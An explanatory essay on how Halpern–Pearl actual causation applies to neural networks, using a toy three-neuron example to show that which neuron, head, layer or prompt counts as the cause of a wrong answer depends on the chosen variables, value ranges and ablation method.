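# How the choice of variables and level of description decides what caused a neural network's failure

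## What an actual cause is, and how a network becomes a causal model

An actual cause is a particular event that brought about another particular event. "Her thirty years of smoking caused her lung cancer" is a claim about actual causation, and it can be false even though "smoking causes lung cancer", a claim about kinds of events, is true. Courts and accident investigators often try to establish actual causes, as does anyone who wants to know why a computer program gave a wrong answer on a given day.

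A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is a very long arithmetic calculation. Engineers can inspect and change every number in it, but they have not agreed on which parts to consider as possible causes. One researcher may look for the cause of a failure among individual units, which can number in the millions, and another among a few dozen layers. Both can apply the same theory of causation correctly and still name different causes for the same failure.

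### Causal models and the Halpern–Pearl definition

Lawyers start from the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails whenever something else would have produced the same result in A's absence. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's influential formal theory of actual causation is largely an attempt to fix this problem. The two computer scientists published the theory in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

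The theory defines actual causes relative to a causal model, which consists of a list of variables, the values each can take, and equations that give the value of one variable from the values of others. Variables with an equation are endogenous, and the rest are exogenous, meaning that the modeller takes their values as given. The actual values of the exogenous variables make up the context, usually written $u$. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops, in which the context determines the values of all the other variables because one can solve the equations in order.

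An intervention on a variable $X$ replaces its equation with a constant. The equals sign therefore works like assignment in a programming language, where the right side determines the left. If the equation is $X = Y + U$, then changing $Y$ changes $X$, but setting $X$ does not change $Y$.

Only endogenous variables can be causes. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) illustrates this with oxygen in a forest fire. Most people who ask about the fire take the oxygen for granted, so they leave it out of the model or make it exogenous, which rules it out as a cause. For a fire on Mount Everest, one might well make oxygen endogenous, which would allow it to be a cause.

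The modified definition of 2015, which is what "actual cause" means here unless another version is named, has three conditions. Let $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ be one variable value or several together, and let $\varphi$ be the effect. Then $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ in model $M$ and context $u$ if:

- **AC1.** Both $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is some set $\vec{W}$ of endogenous variables (possibly empty), and some alternative setting $\vec{x}'$ of $\vec{X}$, such that $\varphi$ fails to happen if one sets $\vec{X}$ to $\vec{x}'$ while holding $\vec{W}$ at its actual values $\vec{w}$. In symbols, $(M,u)\models[\vec{W}\leftarrow\vec{w},\vec{X}\leftarrow\vec{x}']\neg\varphi$.
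- **AC3.** No smaller part of $\vec{X}$ satisfies AC1 and AC2, which makes the cause minimal.

AC2, the main condition, is the but-for test, except that it also allows other variables to be held at their actual values. The variables held fixed, their values and the alternative setting of $\vec{X}$ together form the witness. If $\vec{W}$ is empty and $\vec{X}$ is a single variable, the cause is an ordinary but-for cause. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would have caused it too. When a cause consists of several variable values, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

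The 2005 version also lets one set the variables in $\vec{W}$ to values they did not actually have. It limits this with a sufficiency condition, which requires that the effect still occur when $\vec{X}$ has its actual value, even if only some of the variables in $\vec{W}$ take their new values and any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values.

The 2005 and modified versions give different results in a case that Halpern takes from the philosophical literature. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put in an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because that version lets us suppose that the poison went in. Under the modified version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern grants that intuitions about the case may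 differ. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims instead to show that his is useful. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified definition for neural network outputs.

### One broken bottle, two models

The standard test case comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, even though the bottle would have shattered without her throw.

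The obvious model has three endogenous variables, each 0 or 1: $ST$ (Suzy throws), $BT$ (Billy throws) and $BS$ (the bottle shatters). The equation for the bottle is $BS = ST \vee BT$, meaning that it shatters if at least one of them throws. Setting $ST$ to 0 leaves $BS$ at 1, even if $BT$ is held at its actual value of 1. The same is true of setting $BT$ to 0 and holding $ST$ at 1. The bottle stays intact only if both are set to 0, so the actual cause is the pair $ST=1 \wedge BT=1$, and each throw is part of it. Under the 2005 version, each throw is a cause by itself, since one may test Suzy's throw in a situation where Billy doesn't throw, and vice versa. Neither version distinguishes Suzy's role from Billy's, because the model doesn't represent the fact that Suzy's rock reached the bottle first.

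Halpern and Pearl add two variables, $SH$ (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and $BH$ (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations are now

$$SH = ST,\qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH,\qquad BS = SH \vee BH.$$

Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not. Solving the equations under a few interventions gives:

| | $ST$ | $BT$ | $SH$ | $BH$ | $BS$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
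| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, $BH$ held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is the witness that Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so AC2 permits holding $BH$ at 0, and the bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if he does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits whichever other variables are held at their actual values. His throw is not part of a cause either, because any combination of changes that saves the bottle already contains enough to save it without changing his throw. The 2005 version gives the same result in this model, but the derivation is longer.

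The choice of the two new variables may seem circular, because whoever chose them already believed that Suzy's throw was the cause. Halpern and Pearl raise this worry themselves, and say that one alternative, giving $BS$ separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", borders on cheating. Their better reply is a model whose variables record only whether something hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is already broken, with the same rule at every moment. Suzy's throw is still the cause in this model, so the verdict does not depend on labelling the hits by owner. Halpern and Pearl conclude that the model must still have some variable that would have taken a different value if Billy's rock had shattered the bottle. They compare this to a murder trial in which two people fired, where the side on which the bullet entered the body is the kind of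 fact that settles whose shot killed the victim.

Philosophers call the rock-throwing case preemption, because one of two routes, each sufficient for the effect, cut off the other. In overdetermination, both routes run to completion. If the two rocks had struck together, or if lightning and an arsonist's match had each started a blaze big enough to burn down the forest, neither event would be more of a cause than the other. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) tests its method on these two patterns as archetypes. The three-variable model of the bottle is flawed because it fits both patterns equally well. The modified definition does at least distinguish overdetermination from the case where the forest burns only if lightning and match occur together. Each is a but-for cause in that case, but only part of a cause in the overdetermined one. Under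 the 2005 version, each is a cause in both cases.

### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score (a logit) for every token that could come next. At each position in the text it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector is a running sum of the original encoding and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it. All communication between layers goes through it. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the sum into logits.

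The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. Each head takes something from the running sum at one token and adds a transformed version to the running sum at the same token or a later one. In "The managers of the shop", a head might carry the fact that "managers" is plural to "shop", where the network has to predict "is" or "are". An MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers fixed by training, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple curve. The result is the neuron's activation, and the output of a head or a whole layer is also called an activation.

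According to Elhage and colleagues, the running sum in a large model can have tens of thousands of entries. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 numbers, while an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the running sum has entries.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, which has led many researchers to study features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of a component's activations, in the simplest case a direction, that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Strengthening or suppressing a claimed feature should change the behaviour related to its concept. To find candidate features, researchers often train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries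 from a large learned dictionary. A circuit is a subset of heads, neurons or features, together with the connections among them, that researchers have traced as producing one behaviour.

All of these claims rest on interventions. The two basic ones are ablation, which switches a component off, and patching, which gives it the activation it would have had on a different input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes patching with the prompts "The manager" and "The managers". One runs the network on "The managers" and stores the activation of, say, one head, then runs it on "The manager" and measures how strongly it favours "is" over "are". One then runs "The manager" again with the stored activation in place of the head's own and measures how far the preference shifts. If it shifts a long way towards "are", the head matters for the choice of verb.

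Switching off a component means replacing its output with another value. Mueller notes that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled replacement unless it is the component's normal resting value. The alternatives are the component's average output over ordinary text or its output on an unrelated prompt.

### Reading the calculation as a causal model

A transformer is already most of the way to being a causal model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spelled out the correspondence at Google DeepMind, using a language model with 7 billion weights. The prompt is the exogenous part, so a particular prompt is a context. The activations and outputs are the endogenous variables. The equations are the network's own arithmetic. At a given position, for instance,

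$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $z^{l}$ is the running sum after layer $l$, and $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are what the attention and MLP parts of that layer add to it. Information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so there are no loops. Ablating or patching a component is exactly an intervention in Halpern and Pearl's sense: one deletes the equation for $a^{l}$, writes in a constant and lets the rest of the network recompute.

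Finding an actual cause also requires an effect that either happened or did not, such as "the network answered *are*", and a range of values for each variable. The range matters because AC2 is met if some alternative value would have removed the effect. If a head's activation can be any list of numbers, large enough numbers will probably change almost any answer, so nearly every head becomes a but-for cause of almost any answer. Limiting the alternatives to activations that the head has on real prompts avoids this. McGrath and colleagues did something similar when they took their replacement values from 15 other prompts in the same dataset.

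They also define two measurements, the total effect and the direct effect. The total effect of a component is the change in the output when one replaces its activation and lets everything downstream respond. This is the but-for test, with nothing held fixed. The direct effect is the change when one replaces the activation and holds every other component at its value on the original prompt. AC2 allows one to hold any subset of the other components fixed, and sometimes a cause is revealed only by holding some fixed and leaving others free. For example, Suzy's throw has zero total effect on the bottle, because Billy's rock breaks it if she doesn't throw. Its direct effect is also zero, because the throw works only through $SH$, which is held at 1. The throw turns out to be a cause when one holds $BH$ fixed and lets $SH$ change.

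Neural networks can also contain backup causes. McGrath and colleagues found that a later attention layer often compensates when they ablate an earlier one, and they suggested using the theory of actual causality to decide which of the two is responsible for the output. Mueller argues more generally that intervening on one component at a time will systematically miss causes when several components are each sufficient for the effect.

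### Why the weights do not choose the variables

In most sciences, the hard part of causal analysis is finding the equations. McGrath and colleagues remark that neural networks almost reverse this situation, because they know the causal model with certainty, down to the single weight, and can run any intervention they like. But they lack a reason to treat one set of quantities as the variables, and they write that the correct unit of analysis "still remains unclear". They worked with whole layers and conceded that this was probably too coarse.

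The same calculation can be divided into variables in many ways without changing any output, so more inspection of the weights would not have settled the choice of variables. For example, textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking its heads' results and multiplying the stack by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products. If two heads contribute 3 and 4 to the logit for "are", the network passes on 7. A model with two variables worth 3 and 4 and a model with a single variable worth 7 both describe this arithmetic correctly.

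The running sum gives even more freedom, because we can rotate it without changing the network's behaviour if we rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way. Suppose the sum has two entries, a layer writes $(1, 1)$ into it, and the next layer reads the total of the entries, 2. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the first layer writes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and the next reads $\sqrt{2}$ times the first entry, which is again 2. One variable now carries the whole signal, which two variables shared equally before the rotation.

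This argument has limits. Neurons cannot be rotated this way, because each applies its curve to its own total, and mixing the totals first would change the results. The entries of the running sum should be interchangeable in theory, but in trained models they are not entirely so. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, confirms that individual entries are special and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each entry separately. That may be a reason to look at the entries first, but an accident of the training algorithm is a weak reason to call them the real variables, and the rotated network would still give the same answers.

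The task a network learns also does not determine how its parts divide the work. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on an artificial task made of several independent sub-tasks, so the researchers knew in advance what the network had to compute. The task constrained only the heads' total contribution. Although the network stored the sub-tasks separately, the division of work among the heads did not have to match the division into sub-tasks.

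Features have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls the features from a sparse autoencoder underdetermined because the autoencoder does not find the one true dictionary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions and nodes in a circuit, and attributes this to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

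The modeller even chooses what counts as inside the model and what comes from outside it. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, grants that such choices are to some extent subjective and studies how far verdicts can flip as a modeller adds variables. For networks, the choice determines which things can be causes at all. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, also treat a classifier as a causal model and use the modified definition, but their endogenous variables are the inputs and the output, with one unknown function between them. If a language model is treated this way, a word in the prompt can be a cause of a wrong answer, but an attention head cannot, because heads are not variables in the causal model. In the model of McGrath and colleagues, the prompt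 is the context, so a layer can be a cause but a word in the prompt cannot.

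## One small network, one failure, and a different cause at each level

A network small enough to check by hand already shows the disagreement. It has three neurons, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, each either off (0) or on (1), and it gives a wrong answer whenever at least two of them are on. With $F=1$ standing for failure,

$$F=1 \text{ if } n_1+n_2+n_3\ge 2,\quad\text{and } F=0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

One prompt turns on all three neurons, so the sum is 3 and the network fails. The first two neurons belong to one attention head and the third to another. (In a real transformer neurons sit in the MLPs, so strictly these are three numbers in the outputs of two heads, but the arithmetic is the same.)

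For now, we treat the prompt as exogenous. Every candidate below satisfies AC1, because each variable has its actual value and the failure happened. We therefore need to check only AC2 and AC3.

### Five models of the same failure

At the neuron level, no single neuron satisfies AC2. Switching off one leaves a sum of 2, and the network still fails. Holding the others at their actual values doesn't change this, since they are already on. Switching off two neurons leaves a sum of 1 and removes the failure, so each pair satisfies AC2. Each pair also satisfies AC3, because neither member is enough alone. All three neurons together satisfy AC2 but fail AC3. The three pairs are therefore the actual causes, and each neuron belongs to two of them.

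Such lists grow quickly. If 100 neurons were on and the network failed at a sum of 50 or more, preventing the failure would require switching off 51 of them, and every set of 51 would be a separate actual cause. There are about $10^{29}$ such sets, which is one practical reason to use coarser variables.

**Feature.** Let $f=n_1+n_2+n_3$, which ranges from 0 to 3. Setting $f$ to 0 or 1 removes the failure, so $f=3$ is a but-for cause. AC3 holds automatically for a single but-for cause. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) warns against replacing several variables with their sum if settings with the same sum can have different outcomes. That cannot happen here, because the failure depends only on how many neurons are on. Some philosophers require a cause to match its effect in detail, and they might object that $f=3$ is too specific, since $f=2$ would have produced the same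 failure.

**Heads.** Let $H_1=n_1+n_2=2$ and $H_2=n_3=1$, where $H_1$ can be 0, 1 or 2 and $H_2$ can be 0 or 1. Setting $H_1$ to 0 leaves a total of 1, so $H_1=2$ is a but-for cause. Setting $H_2$ to 0 leaves a total of 2, and the network still fails whether or not we hold $H_1$ fixed, so $H_2=1$ is not a cause. It isn't part of one either, because the only larger set is the pair of both heads, which violates AC3 since changing $H_1$ alone prevents the failure.

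**Layer.** Let $L$ be the layer's whole state $(n_1,n_2,n_3)$, which here is $(1,1,1)$. $L$ has eight possible values, and the network fails on four of them. Setting $L$ to $(0,0,0)$ removes the failure, so $L=(1,1,1)$ is a but-for cause. This is true, but it doesn't identify any particular part of the layer as a cause. The layer's state is also a but-for cause of every other output that some change to the layer would have altered, including all the correct answers.

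**Disposition.** Let $T=1$ if the network has a tendency to fail on prompts of this kind, and $P=1$ if it receives such a prompt, with $F=T\wedge P$. Setting either variable to 0 prevents the failure, so each is a but-for cause, and AC3 rules out the pair as a cause. Setting $T$ to 0 means replacing the network with a differently trained one, whereas the other models only require changing an activation.

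| Level | Variables and actual values | Network fails if | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | $n_1=1,\ n_2=1,\ n_3=1$ | $n_1+n_2+n_3\ge2$ | each of the three pairs |
| Feature | $f=3$ | $f\ge2$ | $f=3$ |
| Heads | $H_1=2,\ H_2=1$ | $H_1+H_2\ge2$ | $H_1=2$ |
| Layer | $L=(1,1,1)$ | at least two entries are 1 | $L=(1,1,1)$ |
| Disposition | $T=1,\ P=1$ | $T=1$ and $P=1$ | $T=1$, and $P=1$ |

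### Conflict and difference of detail

The five rows list different causes, but most of them do not contradict one another. Two models conflict only if the same event is a cause, or part of a cause, in one model and neither in the other.

The neuron and head rows conflict. $H_2=1$ and $n_3=1$ are the same event, but it is part of two causes in the neuron row and none in the head row. An engineer deciding whether the third neuron had anything to do with the failure would get opposite answers from the two rows.

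The conflict comes from AC3, which counts the variables that change and ignores how much each one changes. Switching off neurons $n_1$ and $n_3$ together removes the failure, but switching off either one alone does not. In terms of heads, switching off both changes $H_1$ from 2 to 1 and $H_2$ from 1 to 0. But once $H_1$ is allowed to change, it can also be set to 0, which removes the failure without changing $H_2$. That larger change to $H_1$ requires switching off two neurons but counts as a change to only one head variable, so $H_2$ is superfluous at the level of heads.

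The three neurons play identical roles in the equation for $F$, so nothing about the failure itself distinguishes the third. If $n_2$ and $n_3$ had shared a head and $n_1$ had been alone in the other, $n_1$ would have dropped out instead.

The head model cannot represent switching off $n_1$ without also setting $n_2$. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes this as a partial intervention on the merged variable. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, a coarse model sorts 99 voters into three groups and records only each group's vote total. It isn't clear which change to the totals should correspond to making voter 3 vote yes. Their coarse model works because they allow interventions only on the two advertisements that influence the voters, not on individual votes. A researcher who can overwrite any neuron has no such restriction, which is one reason for the view that a coarse description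 must be checked against the network.

Putting neurons and heads into one model may not settle the matter. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that variables in one model must not be logically related. In their example, a model has one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", so one could set the first to false and the second to true, which is meaningless. If $H_1$ is only a name for $n_1+n_2$, then setting both neurons to 0 and $H_1$ to 2 is meaningless in the same way.

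However, a network might compute the two head totals in separate units further downstream, which a researcher could overwrite independently. The combined model is then legitimate, and in it $H_2=1$ is part of a cause, together with $n_1=1$. Switching off $n_1$ alone lowers $H_1$ to 1 and the total to 2, so the network still fails. Switching off $H_2$ alone has the same result, but switching off both lowers the total to 1 and prevents the failure. Adding the neurons that feed the heads therefore changes whether $H_2=1$ counts as part of a cause, even though every equation among the heads stays the same.

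The feature row is different. If a separate unit computes $f$, the same model can include both $f$ and the neurons. The three pairs remain causes, and $f=3$ is a further cause downstream of them. Halpern describes a similar case, in which a machine adds up two votes and a measure passes if the total is at least 1. Both people vote in favour, and their two votes together are a cause of the measure passing, as they would be without the machine.

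The neuron row and the $f$ row agree about which neurons were involved and differ in how finely they divide them, although they classify one event differently. The event $f=3$ is the same as all three neurons being on, which is not an actual cause in the neuron model. But it fails only AC3, and every neuron in it is part of some cause. AC3 can remove an unneeded neuron from a list of three, but it cannot remove part of the number 3. The same goes for the layer, whose state $(1,1,1)$ is the same event as $f=3$. Even the neuron and head rows agree that $H_1=2$, the same event as $n_1=1 \wedge n_2=1$, is a cause.

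The conflict over the third neuron also depends on the threshold. If the network failed only at a sum of 3, each neuron and each head would be a but-for cause. If it failed at a sum of 1, the only cause would be all three neurons together at the neuron level and both heads together at the head level. In both cases, $n_3$ and $H_2$ would have the same causal status.

### Which values a head can take

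So far $H_1$ could be 0, 1 or 2. Suppose instead that it can only be 1 or 2. Setting $H_1$ to 1 leaves a total of 2, so $H_1=2$ is no longer a cause by itself. Setting $H_2$ to 0 also leaves a total of 2. Doing both leaves a total of 1, so the actual cause is now $H_1=2\wedge H_2=1$, which includes the second head.

Ordinary experimental choices can produce such a restriction. For example, researchers may take replacement activations from a sample of other prompts, as McGrath and colleagues did. If $n_1$ is on for every prompt in the sample, $H_1$ never falls below 1, and the second head becomes part of the cause. With a different sample, the second head might not be part of the cause.

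The method of ablation matters for the same reason. Suppose $H_1$ averages 1.2 over ordinary text and $H_2$ averages 0.5. Replacing $H_1$ with zero removes the failure. Replacing it with its average leaves a total of 2.2, and the network still fails. Replacing both heads with their averages gives 1.7, which removes the failure, so the two heads are a joint cause. Two researchers who study the same heads on the same prompt can therefore disagree about the cause simply because one ablates with zeros and the other with averages.

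Widening the range of values a neuron can take also changes what counts as a cause. If the neurons could take the value $-1$, setting any one of them to $-1$ would leave a sum of 1. Each neuron would then be a but-for cause by itself, and the pairs would fail AC3. $H_2$ would be a but-for cause too, so the conflict with the neurons would disappear.

The 2005 version of the definition depends on the range in another way, because it lets us test $H_2$ while setting $H_1$ to a value it did not have. If we set $H_1$ to 1, the network fails when $H_2$ is 1 but not when $H_2$ is 0. The sufficiency condition also holds, because with $H_2$ at 1 the network fails whether $H_1$ is 1 or its actual value of 2, so $H_2=1$ is a cause. If $H_1$ can only be fully on (2) or fully off (0), we can't run this test. The network always fails with $H_1$ at 2 and never fails with $H_1$ at 0, whatever the value of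 $H_2$, so $H_2=1$ is not a cause.

| Possible values of $H_1$ | Modified definition (2015) | 2005 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | $H_1$ alone | $H_1$ and $H_2$, each a cause |
| 0, 2 | $H_1$ alone | $H_1$ alone |
| 1, 2 | $H_1$ and $H_2$ together | $H_1$ and $H_2$, each a cause |

Under the 2005 version, each neuron is a cause by itself, so with the full range of $H_1$ the neuron-level and head-level results match for the third neuron. The conflict in the main table therefore comes partly from the modified definition. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* prefers the modified definition because it avoids known problems with preemption and spurious causes and is computationally simpler. Those are good reasons, but none of them concerns agreement between levels.

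In a case with the same structure that Halpern discusses, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause. Under the older versions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 0 or 100. Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is. He notes that B would typically count as a contributing cause in law, and asks whether that should depend on how much A was able to dump. He suggests using a separate measure, the degree of blame, which accounts for the companies' uncertainty about the amounts. B can then receive some blame without being a cause.

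Elections show the same sensitivity. In an example that Halpern takes from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 version, the two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory, but they become causes if the ballot also lists a candidate C for whom nobody votes. If eight of A's supporters switched to C, A would have 9 votes, B would have 2 and C would have 8. If one of B's voters then switched to C as well, A and C would tie.

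An example from Halpern and Hitchcock helps show which range is better. A stuck front door opens only if the owner gives it a solid push, so the variable for the push needs only two values, solid or not. If the house also has an alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs a third value for a normal push, which sets off the alarm but doesn't open the door. By this standard $H_1$ needs all three of its values, because the network never fails when $H_1$ is 0, fails at 1 only if $H_2$ is on, and always fails at 2.

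Merging $H_1=1$ and $H_1=2$ into a single value "on" would not be sound either, because they have different outcomes when $H_2$ is off. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives the example of aspirin, where one can merge doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 milligrams into "took aspirin" as long as every dose has the same outcomes.

A modeller could still defend the two values 0 and 2 if $n_1$ and $n_2$ always switch on and off together, because Halpern and Pearl let a modeller exclude settings that are too far-fetched. In their example, a houseplant dies because a friend forgot to water it. Vladimir Putin did not water it either, but the modeller can exclude the setting in which he does. The modeller has to defend each exclusion, and it would be harder to exclude a setting in which a sister with a key to the house waters the plant.

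If we apply this to the neurons and exclude every setting in which $n_1$ and $n_2$ differ, the pairs that include $n_3$ no longer have witnesses. The only remaining cause is $n_1=1\wedge n_2=1$, which is the same event as $H_1=2$. This removes the conflict but relies on a factual claim about the network that someone would have to check.

Anyone who splits one variable into two is therefore claiming that the two can vary independently. Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with a train. An engineer flips a switch, the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left, and it arrives anyway because the tracks rejoin. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip is not a cause of the train's arrival. If each track has its own variable, one can hold "the train is on the left track" at its actual value, false, and undo the flip. The train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive,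 so the flip becomes a cause. Halpern and Pearl accept this result because the second model, unlike the first, can represent a breakdown on one track.

### Making the prompt a variable

The prompt was exogenous in every model except the last, so it could not be a cause. We can make it endogenous by adding a variable $P$ that is 1 for the actual prompt and 0 for an ordinary prompt that turns on none of the neurons. Each neuron's equation is then $n_i=P$. Setting $P$ to 0 turns everything off and removes the failure, so $P=1$ is a but-for cause in the neuron, feature, head and layer models.

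No other verdict changes. The earlier witnesses still work with $P$ left at 1, and AC3 rules out any larger set that contains $P$, because $P$ alone is enough. Conversely, making $P$ exogenous in the disposition model leaves the tendency $T=1$ as the only cause.

In the terms of *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the prompt is a background condition in one model and a potential cause in the other, and this difference does not create the kind of conflict that arises over the third neuron. Someone looking for a defect in the network can treat the prompt as a background condition, while a user who wants to know how to rephrase a question can treat the network as one. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a car accident that a traffic engineer blames on the road design, a sociologist on a nearby pub and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. All three can be right, and one model could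 include all three causes.

Making a variable exogenous is crude, however. Halpern's example is two people in a heavily Republican district who did not vote, Jack, who normally votes Republican, and Jill, who normally votes Democrat. In the obvious model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory under the 2005 version. If their preferences are made exogenous, so that only whether they vote can vary, Jill's abstention is still a cause but Jack's is not. Halpern calls this solution "somewhat draconian", because preferences come in degrees and a variable is either exogenous or not. He prefers to keep such variables endogenous and rank the alternatives by how normal they are. A prompt made of random symbols would then be a better cause of a failure than an everyday question, since replacing the random symbols would make the situation more normal.

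Using a single variable $P$ for the whole prompt is also a choice of level. Suppose instead that the prompt has three words, each with its own variable, and that each word turns on a different neuron. If one word is deleted, two neurons stay on and the network still fails. If two are deleted, it doesn't fail. So no single word is a cause, but every pair of words is, and so is a mixed pair such as the first word and the second neuron.

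## The view that causes are relative to the chosen model

The third neuron is part of a cause of the failure in the neuron model but not in the head model. A relativist about causes holds that both claims are true and complete, and that there is no fact, independent of a model, about whether the neuron was part of a cause. Similarly, a passenger can be moving relative to the road and at rest relative to the car. On this view, the only mistake is to ask what caused the failure without specifying a model.

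### What the modeller decides and what the world decides

According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the modeller picks the variables, and the world then determines which equations among them are correct. Anyone can test an equation by intervening, so the equations are not a matter of taste. But there is generally no objectively right set of variables. Since actual causes depend on the variables as well as the equations, judgments about actual causes are partly subjective. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) compares the variables to the language of a discussion in which nobody can invent new events along the way.

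Halpern and Hitchcock also cite experiments in which people's causal judgments differ even when the equations are the same. In one, a university department allows administrative assistants to take pens from its office but forbids professors to do so. People were more inclined to call the professor's taking a pen a cause than the assistant's, although the situation was otherwise similar.

A choice of model can be subjective and still be bad. Halpern and Hitchcock judge a choice by whether the resulting equations mislead anyone about the effects of interventions, and they derive several rules of thumb from this test. Two of these rules are that a variable needs enough values, as the stuck door illustrated, and that variables must not be logically related, as Martha's hello illustrated.

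The values of one variable must also be mutually exclusive. Someone might model the broken bottle with a single variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. That model cannot represent both rocks hitting or neither, and in it Suzy's throw is no longer a cause. A variable for "the head that produced the answer" would have the same fault, because several heads can contribute to one answer.

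Variables may also need to distinguish events that happen at different times. A careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his campfire will burn down the forest. If $C$ stands for the camping trip and $F$ for a fire at any time, the equations are $C=1-F$ and $F=C$, which have no solution. Using separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June solves the problem. A language model's answer likewise needs a separate variable for each word, because each word becomes part of the text from which the language model computes the next. A single variable for the whole answer would be one of its own causes.

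Some variables presuppose others. If a variable records only whether Jones died just before his 80th birthday or lived on, it has no value if he was never born, so his birth cannot be a cause of his death. Likewise, if $F$ can only be "wrong answer" or "right answer", switching the computer on cannot be a cause of the wrong answer.

Both the neuron model and the head model pass all these tests, so the rules do not settle the conflict over the third neuron. Halpern and Hitchcock expect their considerations to give people grounds for defending or attacking a model, but not usually to single out one set of variables. A lawyer who blames a crash on faulty brakes has to justify her model, and the opposing lawyer has to know which attacks on it are legitimate. Halpern and Pearl had earlier admitted that they had some heuristics for choosing variables but no general theory. Halpern later wrote that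 building a good model is "still more of an art than a science", and warned that people can abuse the choice of variables.

Halpern favours ranking situations by how normal they are for other reasons, but the ranking gives the modeller one more choice. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller could make any causal claim false by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative that could serve as a witness. They reply that psychology and law limit what a modeller can call normal, through statistical frequency, moral rules, institutional policies and the proper functioning of organs and machines. For an attention head, frequency is easy to measure, but proper functioning is harder to define because nobody designed the head to do a particular job.

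### Why relative causes can be more useful

One argument for relativity comes from interventionism, a philosophical theory that ties causation to what people could change by intervening. Suppose that head $P$ adds 3 to the score of a wrong answer but also switches on a later head $R$, which subtracts 3. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the equations are

$$R=P,\qquad Q=3P-3R,$$

where $Q$ is the heads' total contribution. Both heads are on, so $Q=0$, and we can suppose that the network gives the wrong answer whenever $Q$ is at least 0.

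In a model that contains only $P$ and $Q$, switching $P$ off changes nothing, so $P$ is not a cause of the wrong answer. If we add $R$ to the model, we can hold it at 1 while we switch $P$ off. $Q$ then falls to $-3$ and the error disappears, so $P$ is a cause.

A causal claim relative to a list of variables tells a researcher what she can achieve by changing the variables on that list. She would lose this information if we called $P$ a cause outright whenever some set of variables, known or unknown, reveals the dependence. She could then correctly believe that $P$ causes the error without ever having heard of $R$, and have no idea how to use $P$ to correct it. Such cancellations are not rare. Exercise heats the body directly and cools it through sweating, and self-regulating systems tend to work like this. The later layers that McGrath and colleagues saw compensating for ablated ones behave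 similarly, although the compensation need not be exact.

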